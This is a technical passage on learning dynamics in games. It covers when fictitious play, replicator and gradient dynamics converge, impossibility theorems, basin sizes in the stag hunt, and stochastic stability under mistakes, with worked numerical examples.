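Suppose a game's only equilibrium is mixed, and that it and every strategy combination near it pass this test. Smoothed best response then approaches the equilibrium from nearby starting points if the step size is small enough, with an error of order 1/√T after T rounds. If the equilibrium fails the test, some versions of smoothed best response are unstable near it when the smoothing is slight, whatever the step size.

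So and Ma also prove that equilibria that pass the test throughout a neighbourhood are locally Pareto optimal in a restricted sense. If we remove the part of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence, no small joint move would benefit everyone. The stag hunt's mixed equilibrium does not meet this condition, because both hunters gain by moving together. An equilibrium that does meet it can still give everyone a lower actual payoff than another outcome would. Suppose each player in matching pennies also receives 10 whenever the other shows heads. Neither player's incentives change, so learning proceeds as before around an equilibrium worth 5 to each, but they would get 11 and 9 if both always showed heads.

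### Games in which learning converges

In a potential game, a player's gain from changing its own action equals the change in a single function, the potential, which is the same for all players. For the stag hunt, the potential can be 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ. If players change one at a time, and only when they gain, the potential rises at every change. With finitely many actions, the process must stop at a pure equilibrium, but this doesn't tell us which one. The potential is also a poor guide to welfare, since here it is highest at the equilibrium with the lower payoffs. If players move simultaneously, the process may never stop, as with the hunters who swap forever.

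Learning can fail to converge even in coordination games. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* gives examples in which players using fictitious play never learn to coordinate. Players who eventually forget old observations and sometimes act at random do learn to coordinate in the long run.

Weakly acyclic games are a broader class. From every combination of pure actions, some sequence of improving changes by one player at a time leads to a pure equilibrium, though other sequences may cycle. A rule that picks a random player and a random improvement will eventually reach a pure equilibrium, but it may take a very long time.

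*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies a family of deterministic learning rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each agent adds up what each of its actions would have earned, then chooses the action probabilities that maximize the expected total minus a penalty that depends on those probabilities. One choice of penalty gives replicator dynamics. An attractor is a set that draws in all nearby starting points and that the dynamics do not leave. In a weakly acyclic game without ties, under replicator dynamics and similar members of the family, the attractors that contain no smaller attractor are exactly the strict equilibria. This does not establish that every starting point leads to a strict equilibrium. However, the class of weakly acyclic games is large. The paper cites a proof that, if each player has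 few actions, the proportion of games with a pure equilibrium that are weakly acyclic approaches 1 as players are added.

Strongly monotone games have the strongest guarantee. Let F(x) list the slope of each player's payoff in its own strategy. The condition is that, for some μ > 0 and any two states x and y,

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −μ‖x − y‖².

Such a game has at most one equilibrium, and gradient learners with small enough steps reach it from any starting point. For example, two firms with no costs choose quantities q₁ and q₂ and sell at a price of 10 − q₁ − q₂. The Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), with eigenvalues −1 and −3, and both firms end up producing 10/3. Each earns 11.1, although each would earn 12.5 if both produced 2.5. The stag hunt doesn't meet the condition, because it has several equilibria. No finite game with mixed strategies can meet it, because the Jacobian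 has zeros on its diagonal.

Learning that is guaranteed to converge may also do so slowly. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' action frequencies under fictitious play always approach equilibrium, but Daskalakis and Pan showed that the error can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) when each player has n actions. With ten actions, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

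### Shapley's cycle

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail with only three actions each. In a simple version of his game, the row player wants to match the column player, who wants to be one step away:

| Payoffs (row, column) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

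In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. If they start at row 1 and column 1, the column player eventually switches to 3, then the row player switches to 3, then the column player to 2, and so on through six combinations and back to the start. A player switches only when the accumulated evidence for a new action overtakes that for the old one, and the evidence to overcome keeps growing. Apart from rounding, each run on one combination is as long as the previous run plus the run three before it. Runs therefore lengthen by a factor of about 1.47, and each full cycle takes almost ten times as long as the last. The frequencies of play keep swinging and never converge to one third.

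The players together earn 1 in every round this way, but only 2/3 on average at the equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites a family of three-player games in which a six-step cycle pays arbitrarily more than the Nash equilibrium. It also proves that a cycle of improving changes is an attractor of replicator dynamics if no improving change leads out of it.

Analysts can find some attractors by drawing an arrow for every improving change and looking for sets that no arrow leaves. Abbadi and colleagues show that this works for a set formed by restricting each player to some of its actions, but not in general. They construct a game with three players, each with two actions, in which no arrow leaves a certain set, yet play that starts close to the set drifts away. While the first two players are still mixing, the third gains on average by an action that leads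 out of the set. This gain does not appear in the arrows, which are drawn only between pure combinations. Whether a set is an attractor can therefore depend on the size of payoffs as well as their order.

Their remedy is a condition on payoffs. It compares each combination inside the set with each one outside by adding up what every player would gain by switching alone to its part of the outside combination. If all these sums are negative, the set is an attractor. For replicator dynamics, sums of zero are also acceptable if no arrow leaves the set. This weaker condition covers Shapley's cycle in versions without ties. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose replacing Nash equilibrium as the predicted outcome with the states to which the dynamics can keep returning, allowing for arbitrarily small errors.

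### Two impossibility theorems

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no rule in a large class of uncoupled rules converges in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly all the rules in use are uncoupled. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules without further memory, and it requires all eigenvalues at the equilibrium to have negative real parts.

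One of their proofs uses a game with three players and two actions, in which each player wants to differ from the next. At the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 0.5. A small change in player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51 and leaves the other two at 0.5. A rule that converges in the altered game must leave player 1 at rest at this new equilibrium. Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at that point in the original game. Player 1's rate of change therefore does not respond to its own probability, and the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The same argument applies to the other players, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

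Dropping an assumption can restore convergence. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proves that, under a technical condition, players can make an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium locally stable by keeping extra variables suited to the game. The same variables also work for games close to it. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can also reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in any game that has such an equilibrium. For example, each player could repeat their action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and their own was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. In the stag hunt, this rule would be equally likely to end at stag or at hare.

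*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) covers any continuous, deterministic dynamics that leave every Nash equilibrium fixed, whether or not the rules are uncoupled. Under the paper's definition, dynamics converge only if some quantity falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. The proof uses a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If such a quantity existed, the dynamics would eventually squeeze the whole space of strategies into a thin tube around the loop. That is impossible, because a continuous squeeze of this kind preserves the number of holes, and the tube has a hole while the space of strategies has none. No such dynamics can therefore meet the definition in this game.

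It is easy to overstate this result. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that simply heading straight for one chosen equilibrium works from every start in every game. In the game with the loop, this violates the definition because some paths run from near one equilibrium on the loop to another, so no quantity can fall along them and also be constant on the loop. Games with such loops are also exceptional. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and heading for one of them satisfies the definition. (Milionis and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for a set of games that is not negligibly small, but it concerns convergence to approximate equilibria and requires every one of them to be a fixed point.)

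Moving straight toward an equilibrium requires computing it first, and computer scientists expect no efficient method for doing so in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has a similar problem, because if agents could compute each step efficiently in every game, there would also be an efficient way to find equilibria. They prove this for the straight-line rule, but the general conjecture is open. These results don't rule out a simple rule converging in a particular market, so the analyst still has to examine the specific game.

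### What no-regret learning guarantees

In every game, no-regret agents are guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but only in the frequencies of their joint actions over time. A probability distribution over joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would earn more on average by committing in advance to a single action while the others' play stayed the same.

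This set can be large. In the stag hunt, let s be the probability that both hunt stag, h the probability that both hunt hare, and m the probability of each of the two mismatches. The conditions reduce to s ≥ 3m and h ≥ m/3. Both pure equilibria satisfy these, and so does every mixture of the two, such as hunting stag together on even days and hare on odd ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't select an equilibrium, and ensures only that each hunter averages at least 3 in the long run, which it could get by always hunting hare.

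The guarantee is more useful in two-player constant-sum games because coarse correlated equilibria there amount to Nash equilibria, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes. In matching pennies, each player's average strategy therefore approaches playing each side half the time. The players' current strategies need not converge, however. Milionis and colleagues cite no-regret rules whose play in such games is periodic or even chaotic while the averages converge.

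Bichler and colleagues warn that in other games the set can include dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.6 each for a draw, and each also has an inferior copy of every action that always pays 0.1 less. If they use only the copies, always draw, and play each copy a third of the time, each earns 0.5 per round. Always playing any one original action instead would earn (0.6 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.2, so neither player has any regret, although every action they take is dominated. Agents using multiplicative weights would abandon the copies, because the gap between each original's total payoff and its copy's grows by 0.1 every round. An analyst who knows the actual learning rule can often rule out outcomes that the no-regret guarantee allows.

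## Finding which starting points lead to which equilibrium

Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt are stable under replicator dynamics, so the local test doesn't show which one a pair of hunters will reach. The outcome depends on where they start and how they learn. Let hunter 1 start with probability x of hunting stag and hunter 2 with probability y, with every point (x, y) in the unit square equally likely. If the hunters learn separately, they end up hunting stag from 8.3% of these points under best-response dynamics, 12.5% under gradient dynamics and 16.1% under replicator dynamics.

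### Three boundaries in the stag hunt

If x and y are both above 3/4, stag is the better action for both hunters, and all three rules lead to the stag equilibrium. If both are below 3/4, all three lead to hare. The rules can disagree only when one hunter starts above the threshold and the other below it. Suppose x is above and y below. Hare is then better for hunter 1 and stag is better for hunter 2, so x falls while y rises. If y rises to 3/4 before x falls to it, both hunters end up hunting stag. If x gets there first, both end up hunting hare.

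Under best-response dynamics, x and the gap 1 − y both shrink in proportion to e^(−t). Hunter 1 reaches the threshold when x has shrunk by a factor of 4x/3, and hunter 2 reaches it when the gap has shrunk by a factor of 4(1 − y). Hunter 2 reaches it first if y > 1 − x/3. This condition adds a triangle of area 1/96 to the stag basin, and the mirror-image case adds another. The square where both start above 3/4 has area 1/16, so the basin's total area is 1/12.

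The gradient dynamics are ẋ = 4y − 3 and ẏ = 4x − 3. Adding them shows that x + y changes at the rate 4(x + y) − 6, so it rises if it starts above 3/2 and falls if it starts below. The boundary is the line x + y = 3/2, and the triangle above it has area 1/8.

Replicator dynamics multiply these rates by x(1 − x) and y(1 − y). Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the ratio of x³(1 − x) to y³(1 − y) never changes along a path. At the mixed equilibrium the ratio is 1, so every path that leads there must satisfy

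x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y).

The boundary is the solution of this equation that runs along a curve from (1, 0) through (3/4, 3/4) to (0, 1). The diagonal x = y is also a solution, but hunters on it move away from the mixed equilibrium. To find the area above the curve, let s = x + y. The curve then satisfies (x − y)² = s²(3 − 2s)/(2s − 1), and integrating its width from s = 1 to s = 3/2 gives an area of 3π/16 − 1/4 between the curve and the line x + y = 1. The part of the square above that line has area 1/2, so the area above the curve is 3/4 − 3π/16, or 16.1% of the square.

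Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, found a constant of this kind for a family of coordination games. When the threshold is w/(w + 1), the expression is pʷ(1 − p). Setting w = 3 gives the curve above. In their stag hunt, which has different payoffs and a threshold of 2/3, the stag basin covers 26.4% of the square.

| Rule | Lowest y that leads to stag if x = 0.8 | Lowest y that leads to stag if x = 0.95 | Stag basin |
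| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best response | 0.733 | 0.683 | 8.3% |
| Gradient | 0.700 | 0.550 | 12.5% |
| Replicator | 0.695 | 0.420 | 16.1% |

The difference comes from how fast each hunter's strategy changes relative to the other's. Suppose x = 0.95 and y = 0.6. Best-response dynamics lower x at a rate of 0.95 and raise y at only 0.4, so hunter 1 gives up on stag before hunter 2 commits to it. Gradient dynamics lower x at 0.6 and raise y at 0.8, which is just fast enough for hunter 2 to commit first. Under replicator dynamics, a hunter who is almost certain to choose an action changes slowly, so x falls at 0.03 while y rises at 0.19.

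In a single population, relative speed doesn't matter, and all three rules lead to stag if more than 3/4 of the population starts out playing it, which is true of a quarter of possible starts. An analyst who modelled two separate learners as one population would therefore overestimate the chance of stag, by a factor of three if the learners follow best-response dynamics.

Replicator dynamics are not better in general at finding good equilibria. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in symmetric two-player, two-action potential games with two strict equilibria, gradient dynamics reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often than replicator dynamics if and only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant, which it is not in this stag hunt. If a hare were worth 1, the threshold would be 1/4 and the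 ranking would reverse: the stag basin would cover 91.7% of the square under best response, 87.5% under gradient dynamics and 83.9% under replicator dynamics. In both versions, the risk-dominated equilibrium has a larger basin under replicator dynamics than under the other two rules.

These percentages also depend on the assumption of uniform starts. If both hunters start with probabilities of hunting stag drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1, they reach stag from about 52% of starts under best response, 72% under gradient and 74% under replicator dynamics. If both always start at 1/2, a common default for learning programs, they never reach stag. Softmax choice and opponent-aware learning also move the boundaries, and agents that keep making mistakes can cross a boundary after they have settled.

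Panageas and Piliouras use basins to judge how well a game turns out on average. They average the total payoff across equilibria, weighting each by the size of its basin, and divide the best possible total by that average. They call this ratio the average price of anarchy. For this stag hunt under replicator dynamics, it is 4/3.16, or 1.27. The ordinary price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium regardless of the size of its basin, which can be misleading. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes a potential game in which gradient-like learners never approach the worst equilibrium if they start with positive probability on every action.

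### How a third action can separate the rules

In the two-hunter game, the three rules still agree from more than nine-tenths of starting points. Golman and Page prove that with three actions, even in a single population, best-response and replicator dynamics can disagree almost everywhere. Their game has a parameter N:

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
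| 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For N above 1, everyone playing action 1 is a strict equilibrium worth 1 to each player, and everyone playing action 2 is a strict equilibrium worth 2. Everyone playing action 3 is not an equilibrium, because a player would do better by switching to action 2. The theorem is that the share of starting points from which the two rules reach the same equilibrium shrinks to zero as N grows. When N is large, best-response dynamics lead to action 2 from almost all starting points, while replicator dynamics lead to action 1.

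When N = 5, action 2 earns −123 against action 1. If a third of the population starts on each action, the average payoffs are −1.4 for action 1, −39.7 for action 2 and 0 for action 3.

Action 3 is initially the best response, so under best-response dynamics the population moves towards it. Agents leave actions 1 and 2 at the same proportional rate, although action 2 is doing far worse. When both shares have fallen to 1.6%, action 2's payoff, 2 − 125x₁, rises to zero. Too few agents now use action 1 to reduce that payoff much, and action 2 earns 2 against the 96.8% of agents using action 3. From then on action 2 is the best response, and the population moves to it.

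Under replicator dynamics, an action's share grows when its payoff is above the population average, which is −13.7. Action 1 is well above that, so it grows along with action 3, while action 2 collapses. By the time action 2 is down to 0.5%, about 49.5% of the population uses action 1 and 50% uses action 3. Action 1 was losing only because of its meetings with action 2. With those meetings now rare, action 1 earns about 0.37 while action 3 earns zero, so action 1 takes over.

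Neither equilibrium uses action 3, but it is responsible for the split. If we delete it and start with half the population on each remaining action, action 1 earns −2 and action 2 earns −60.5, and both rules lead to action 1. With action 3 available, best responders gather there and wait, in effect, until action 1 has become rare. (No agent plans this.)

The proof also uses extreme payoffs to guarantee disagreement from nearly all starting points. For N above 2, the rules always disagree if actions 1 and 2 both start with shares above 1/N. This condition covers a fraction (1 − 2/N)² of the starting points, or 36% for N = 5. Guaranteeing disagreement from 90% of starting points this way requires N to be at least 39, and action 2 then earns −59,317 against action 1. The true region of disagreement can be larger than the guaranteed one, but Golman and Page observe that some payoffs apparently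 must grow without limit in any construction of this kind.

They also give a necessary condition for the two rules to disagree almost everywhere in a family of games. For pure equilibria that are uniformly evolutionarily stable, the share of starting points at which the equilibrium action is the best response must shrink to zero as the parameter goes to its limit. At such an equilibrium, the equilibrium action earns more than the population average throughout some surrounding region, and this region does not shrink in that limit.

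Close to the equilibrium, the action earns more than average, so replicator dynamics increase its share until everyone uses it. Wherever the action is also the best response, best-response dynamics move straight to the same equilibrium. If the set of points where it is the best response does not vanish, neither does that set's overlap with the region around the equilibrium, and both rules reach the equilibrium from any point in the overlap.

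An analyst can use this as a quick check, because finding the best response at each starting point requires no simulation. If each equilibrium action is the best response over a large part of the space, the two rules probably lead to the same equilibrium from many starting points. If some other action is the best response almost everywhere, the choice of rule could matter a great deal, though this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

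The result does not depend on the exact equations. Golman and Page extend it to a comparison between two broad classes of learning rules. Under the first, every action that earns more than average becomes more common. Under the second, agents abandon all actions below some payoff percentile equally fast.

### A stag hunt with a predator

Golman and Page admit that none of their three-action games may be likely to arise in the real world, and they offer a four-action stag hunt as something closer to it:

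| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (hare) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (stag) | 1 | N + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (predator) | 0 | 0 | 0 | N² |
| 4 (prey) | 0 | 0 | −N² | 0 |

Action 4 is a failed attempt at cooperation that action 3 can exploit. Hare always has a higher payoff than action 4, so a game theorist would normally delete action 4. Action 3 is then also worse than hare, and deleting it leaves an ordinary stag hunt in which stag is the better choice if more than 1/N of the population hunts stag.

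Deleting them changes the prediction. Let N = 5 and start with a quarter of the population on each action. The payoffs are 2 for hare, 2.25 for stag, 6.25 for the predator and −6.25 for the prey. Best responders switch to predator, and the other three shares shrink together. When each reaches 8%, the predator's payoff has fallen to that of hare. Stag's payoff is then only 1.4, because the share of stag hunters has dropped below 20%, the level at which stag matches hare. The population therefore ends up hunting hare.

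Under replicator dynamics, the predators' gains and the prey's losses cancel in the population average, which starts at 1.06. Stag earns more than this average, so its share grows from the start. Golman and Page show that this share never falls once it is at least 1/N, and the population reaches the stag equilibrium, where everyone earns 6 instead of 2. In the three-action game, best-response dynamics reached the better equilibrium, so neither rule has a general advantage.

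This game still needs large payoffs for near-total disagreement. The proof's bounds guarantee that the rules disagree from at least 34% of starting points at N = 10 and at least 91% at N = 100, where a successful predator earns 10,000. By contrast, the two rules rarely disagree in the Haruvy–Stahl game, whose payoffs all lie between 20 and 70. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that the choice between these rules usually decides the outcome. It is more useful as a warning about situations where an action earns high payoffs at first but stops doing so as others adapt, because differences between the rules have time to accumulate while the action is attractive. A trading strategy that profits from inexperienced traders is a plausible example.

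### Populations that mix learning rules

Real populations probably contain more than one kind of learner. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) shows that a mixed population does not always reach an equilibrium that one of its component rules would have reached.

His agents learn by imitation. An agent picks another at random and decides whether to copy its action. Under the imitate-the-best protocol, it copies only if that action is currently the best response. If every action is in use, this produces the same paths as best-response dynamics, but at a different speed. Under the replicator protocol, the agent copies with a probability that rises in proportion to the action's payoff, from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. In a mixed population, each agent uses the replicator protocol with probability p and imitate-the-best otherwise.

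The game has five actions and, again, a large parameter N:

| Action | Payoff | Protocol that leads to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | N against action 5, otherwise 0 | Neither |
| 2 | ln N, less N against actions 3 and 4 | Imitate the best |
| 3 | 1 against itself, 1 − 1/N against action 4, otherwise 0 | Replicator |
| 4 | 1 − 1/N, plus 1/N² against itself | Any mixture of the two |
| 5 | −N² | Neither |

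Action 1 is the best response from almost every starting point because it exploits action 5, but its payoff falls as agents abandon action 5. Under imitate-the-best, agents leave the other four actions equally fast. Actions 3 and 4 become rare and no longer reduce action 2's payoff, so action 2 replaces action 1 as the best response.

Under the replicator protocol, action 5's payoff is so low that every other action does well by comparison. Actions 3 and 4 stay common enough to suppress action 2, and action 3 wins because it gains more from its own spread. In the mixed population, actions 3 and 4 decline, but more slowly than action 5, and they remain common enough to suppress action 2. Action 4 has a higher payoff than action 3 while action 1 is common, so action 4 is the best response when action 1 fades. The imitate-the-best part of the mixture then helps action 4 spread.

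Golman emphasizes that an arbitrarily small chance of using the second protocol can change the outcome. That is true in the limit, but his proof needs a large N because it requires action 4's initial share to exceed ln N/Nᵖ. If a fifth of the population starts on action 4 and agents use the two protocols equally often, N has to be above about 1,300. If they use the replicator protocol 1% of the time, N has to be above about 10³⁶². The effect might appear at much smaller values than the proof needs, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a 1% minority of unusual learners to redirect a population in a game with ordinary payoffs. A more even mixture is worth simulating separately.

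### Estimating basins in larger games

Exact boundaries are rare because finding them requires quantities that stay constant along every path, as the ratio does in the stag hunt, and larger games need more of these quantities. Panageas and Piliouras study a star network, in which a central player plays the same two-action coordination game with each of n neighbours. They find n constant quantities and use them to compute which equilibrium any starting point leads to, without simulating the path.

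In most games, the analyst has to run the dynamics. With two variables, a grid works well. Using 100 values of each variable takes 10,000 runs and shows the shape of the basins as well as their size. The stag hunt needs fewer runs, because raising either hunter's initial probability of hunting stag never turns a stag outcome into a hare outcome. For each x, the analyst can therefore locate the critical y to within 0.001 in ten runs by repeatedly halving the interval.

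Grids become impractical as players are added. With 100 grid points per player, ten players with two actions each would need 10²⁰ runs. Random starting points avoid this problem because the error in an estimated basin share does not depend on the number of variables. With n random starts and a true share of b, the standard error is √(b(1 − b)/n). For the gradient rule's 12.5% share, that is 3.3 percentage points with 100 starts and about 1 point with 1,000. A hundred starts per rule would therefore not reliably distinguish the gradient rule from the replicator rule in the stag hunt.

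Sampling can miss small basins. A basin that covers one start in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws. If none of n draws reaches a given equilibrium, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that its basin covers less than about 3/n of the starting points. The analyst may also misclassify runs that start near a basin boundary by stopping them too early. These runs pass close to an unstable equilibrium, where payoff differences are tiny and movement is slow.

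Sakos and colleagues used sampling to extend their comparison to two-player games with up to 20 actions. They generated 100 random games of each size and ran both rules from 1,000 starting points in each game. With 20 actions, the average price of anarchy was about 1.11 for gradient dynamics and 1.21 for replicator dynamics, so both usually did well. But players in these games earn a payoff only when their actions match, and the equilibria with higher payoffs are also less risky. The results are therefore weak evidence about games like the stag hunt with hares worth 3, where payoff and risk conflict.

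A Lyapunov certificate proves convergence from every starting point in a region, whereas a simulation covers only the starting points that were run. In the method Bichler and colleagues describe, the analyst chooses a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, then works out where the dynamics make V fall. If the set where V ≤ c is bounded and V falls everywhere in it except at the equilibrium, the whole set belongs to the equilibrium's basin of attraction.

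For the stag equilibrium under gradient dynamics, a natural Lyapunov function is the squared distance to the equilibrium, V = (1 − x)² + (1 − y)². With a = 1 − x and b = 1 − y, V falls wherever a + b > 8ab. The largest quarter-circle around the equilibrium inside which this holds has radius √2/4, or about 0.354, and touches the true basin's boundary at the mixed equilibrium. It covers 9.8% of the square, while the true basin covers 12.5%.

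Choosing V = 2 − x − y instead certifies the entire basin as c approaches 1/2, because this V falls wherever x + y > 3/2. A certified region may therefore be small because V was poorly chosen, even when the basin is large.

Bichler and colleagues warn against skipping the last step and treating every point where V falls as part of the basin. At (1, 0), for example, the squared distance to the stag equilibrium is falling because hunter 2 is moving towards stag, but under gradient dynamics this pair ends up hunting hare.

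Their example is the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. Using squared distance, they certify a region that works out at about 31% of the starting points for one equilibrium, while half of all starting points actually lead there. They also describe a market model in which the method breaks down. Two firms choose quantities between 0 and 1, and gradient learners reach the only equilibrium, 2/3 each, from any start. If the firms can choose only multiples of 1/7, there are three pure equilibria, at (4/7, 5/7), (5/7, 4/7) and (5/7, 5/7). None is strict, because in each at least one firm is indifferent between two quantities. A certificate for a single equilibrium point no longer applies, so the analyst has to show convergence to a set containing all three. This problem will come up regularly, since pricing and bidding programs often choose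 from a list of discrete values.

### How hard it can be to predict the endpoint

For some processes, there is probably no general way to predict the endpoint much faster than by following the path. Goldberg and colleagues proved this kind of result for the tracing procedure, and their method shows why prediction is hard.

Suppose a network has 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one arrow coming in and one going out. A short program computes any node's neighbours, so the network doesn't have to be written out. One known node has an arrow going out and none coming in, and following the arrows from it eventually leads to a dead end. Finding any end of any path, other than the known node, is about as hard as finding any Nash equilibrium. Finding the end of the path that starts at the known node is harder. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) recounts Christos Papadimitriou's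 proof that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

The two problems differ in how easily a solution can be checked. It is easy to confirm that a given node is a dead end, but there is no known short proof that it is the end of the right path. With n = 50, that path could pass through about 10¹⁵ nodes.

Goldberg and colleagues construct two-player games in which an equilibrium solver's path corresponds to a path through such a network. Their result covers the Lemke–Howson algorithm, the classical solver for two-player games, whichever starting choice the user makes. It also covers homotopy methods, which track an equilibrium from an easy game to the real one, much as the tracing procedure does. The tracked path can double back exponentially many times, as the game moves part of the way towards the real one and then part of the way back.

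Solvers follow these paths, but people and programs that learn by playing do not. Goldberg and colleagues point out a similar result that is closer to learning. In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. Congestion games are potential games, so players who take turns making changes that improve their own outcomes always stop at an equilibrium. In the worst case this takes exponentially many steps, and finding an equilibrium that the process can reach from a given starting point is PSPACE-complete.

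Worst-case results do not make every game hard. In the stag hunt, a one-line formula shows which equilibrium each starting point leads to. An analyst can also check from the payoffs whether an outcome is an equilibrium of a large market, by testing whether any player would gain by deviating. But because predicting where learning leads can be hard, a claim that agents will reach that equilibrium from their present behaviour may require more evidence. The analyst may have to ask for the simulation runs, the distribution of starting points and the exact update rule, and then repeat the runs.

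## Predicting the long run when agents keep experimenting or making mistakes

A map of basins predicts where agents settle if they never deviate from their update rule. Real agents also make mistakes, misjudge payoffs or try something new. A long enough run of these deviations will move a population into another basin, and a later run will move it back. Eventually the starting point stops mattering, and the analyst can instead ask what share of its time the population spends at each equilibrium.

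Dean Foster and Peyton Young analysed a process of this kind in 1990. In 1993, Young developed the idea into what is now the standard method, which compares how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. Kandori, Mailath and Rob did so separately that year in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*.

### Twenty hunters who sometimes err

Suppose twenty stag hunters meet at random. At each step, one randomly chosen hunter revises their action. With probability 1 − ε, the hunter chooses the best response to the current shares of hunters playing each action, and with probability ε, the other action. The number hunting stag is then the state of a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

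If ε is zero, the chain ends at all-hare or all-stag and stays there. If ε is positive, the chain can get from any state to any other, so it has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state, wherever it starts. A state is stochastically stable if its share approaches a positive number as ε goes to zero.

The resistance of a transition is the number of mistakes it requires. A transition with resistance r has a probability that shrinks like ε^r, so when mistakes are rare, the number required affects the probability more than any other factor. In the stag hunt, five mistakes take the population from 20 stag hunters to 15, which is the 3/4 threshold. From there, it can move to all-hare without another mistake. Getting from all-hare to the threshold takes 15 mistakes.

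Because the hunters move one at a time, the exact ratio of time spent in each state is also easy to calculate. The chain spends ((1 − ε)/ε)¹⁰ times as long at all-hare as at all-stag, or about 3.5 billion times when ε = 0.1. All-hare is the only stochastically stable state. The same count favours the risk-dominant equilibrium in every symmetric two-action coordination game with a large enough population, because its basin is wider.

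Here the threshold falls exactly on a possible state, so the number of mistakes needed depends on what indifferent hunters do. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, have them toss a coin, so leaving all-stag takes 5 mistakes and leaving all-hare takes 15. Leaving all-stag would take 6 if indifferent hunters always chose stag, and leaving all-hare would take 16 if they always chose hare.

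Hunters who leave themselves out of the count are never indifferent, because three quarters of 19 is not a whole number. When 15 hunt stag, each stag hunter sees 14 others doing so and prefers hare, while each hare hunter sees 15 and prefers stag. If they revise one at a time, it again takes 5 mistakes to leave all-stag and 15 to leave all-hare. If they all revise at once, everyone switches, which leaves only 5 stag hunters, and the population falls back to all-hare. Leaving all-hare then takes 16 mistakes. The prediction is the same in both cases. If a hare were worth 2, however, both counts would be 10 and the rule for ties could decide the outcome.

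### Trees for three or more resting states

With more than two resting states, the route of least resistance between two of them may pass through a third, so comparing exits one by one is not enough. Young's solution is to compare trees. To test a state, the analyst makes it the root and draws one arrow out of every other resting state, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The stochastically stable states are the roots of the trees whose arrows have the lowest total resistance among all such trees.

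A population with mixed attitudes to risk can have three resting states. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026), Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang give agents the same payoffs but let them value gambles differently. An agent with risk parameter β values an uncertain payoff π at (1/β) log E[e^(βπ)], where E is the average over the possible payoffs. An agent with a positive β likes risk. With their example values, β is 2 for half of the twenty hunters and −0.5 for the rest. The risk-seekers then prefer stag when at least 3 of the 20 hunt it, and the risk-averse only when at least 18 do. A split, with the risk-seekers hunting stag and the others hunting hare, is therefore a resting state, as are all hunting stag and all hunting hare.

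| Root | Arrows and their resistances | Cost of tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hare | All stag to split (3), split to all hare (8) | 11 |
| Split | All hare to split (3), all stag to split (3) | 6 |
| All stag | All hare to split (3), split to all stag (8) | 11 |

The split is the only stochastically stable state, and its average payoff is lower than that of either alternative. In the split, stag hunters earn 2 each and hare hunters earn 3, for an average of 2.5. Everyone earns 3 if all hunt hare and 4 if all hunt stag.

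### Log-linear learning

In the count above, every mistake is equally likely, however much payoff the player loses by it. Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced to game theory in 1993, makes mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose. One randomly chosen player revises at a time, picking an action by applying softmax to the payoffs its actions would earn against the others' current actions. The noise level is the temperature, 1/β.

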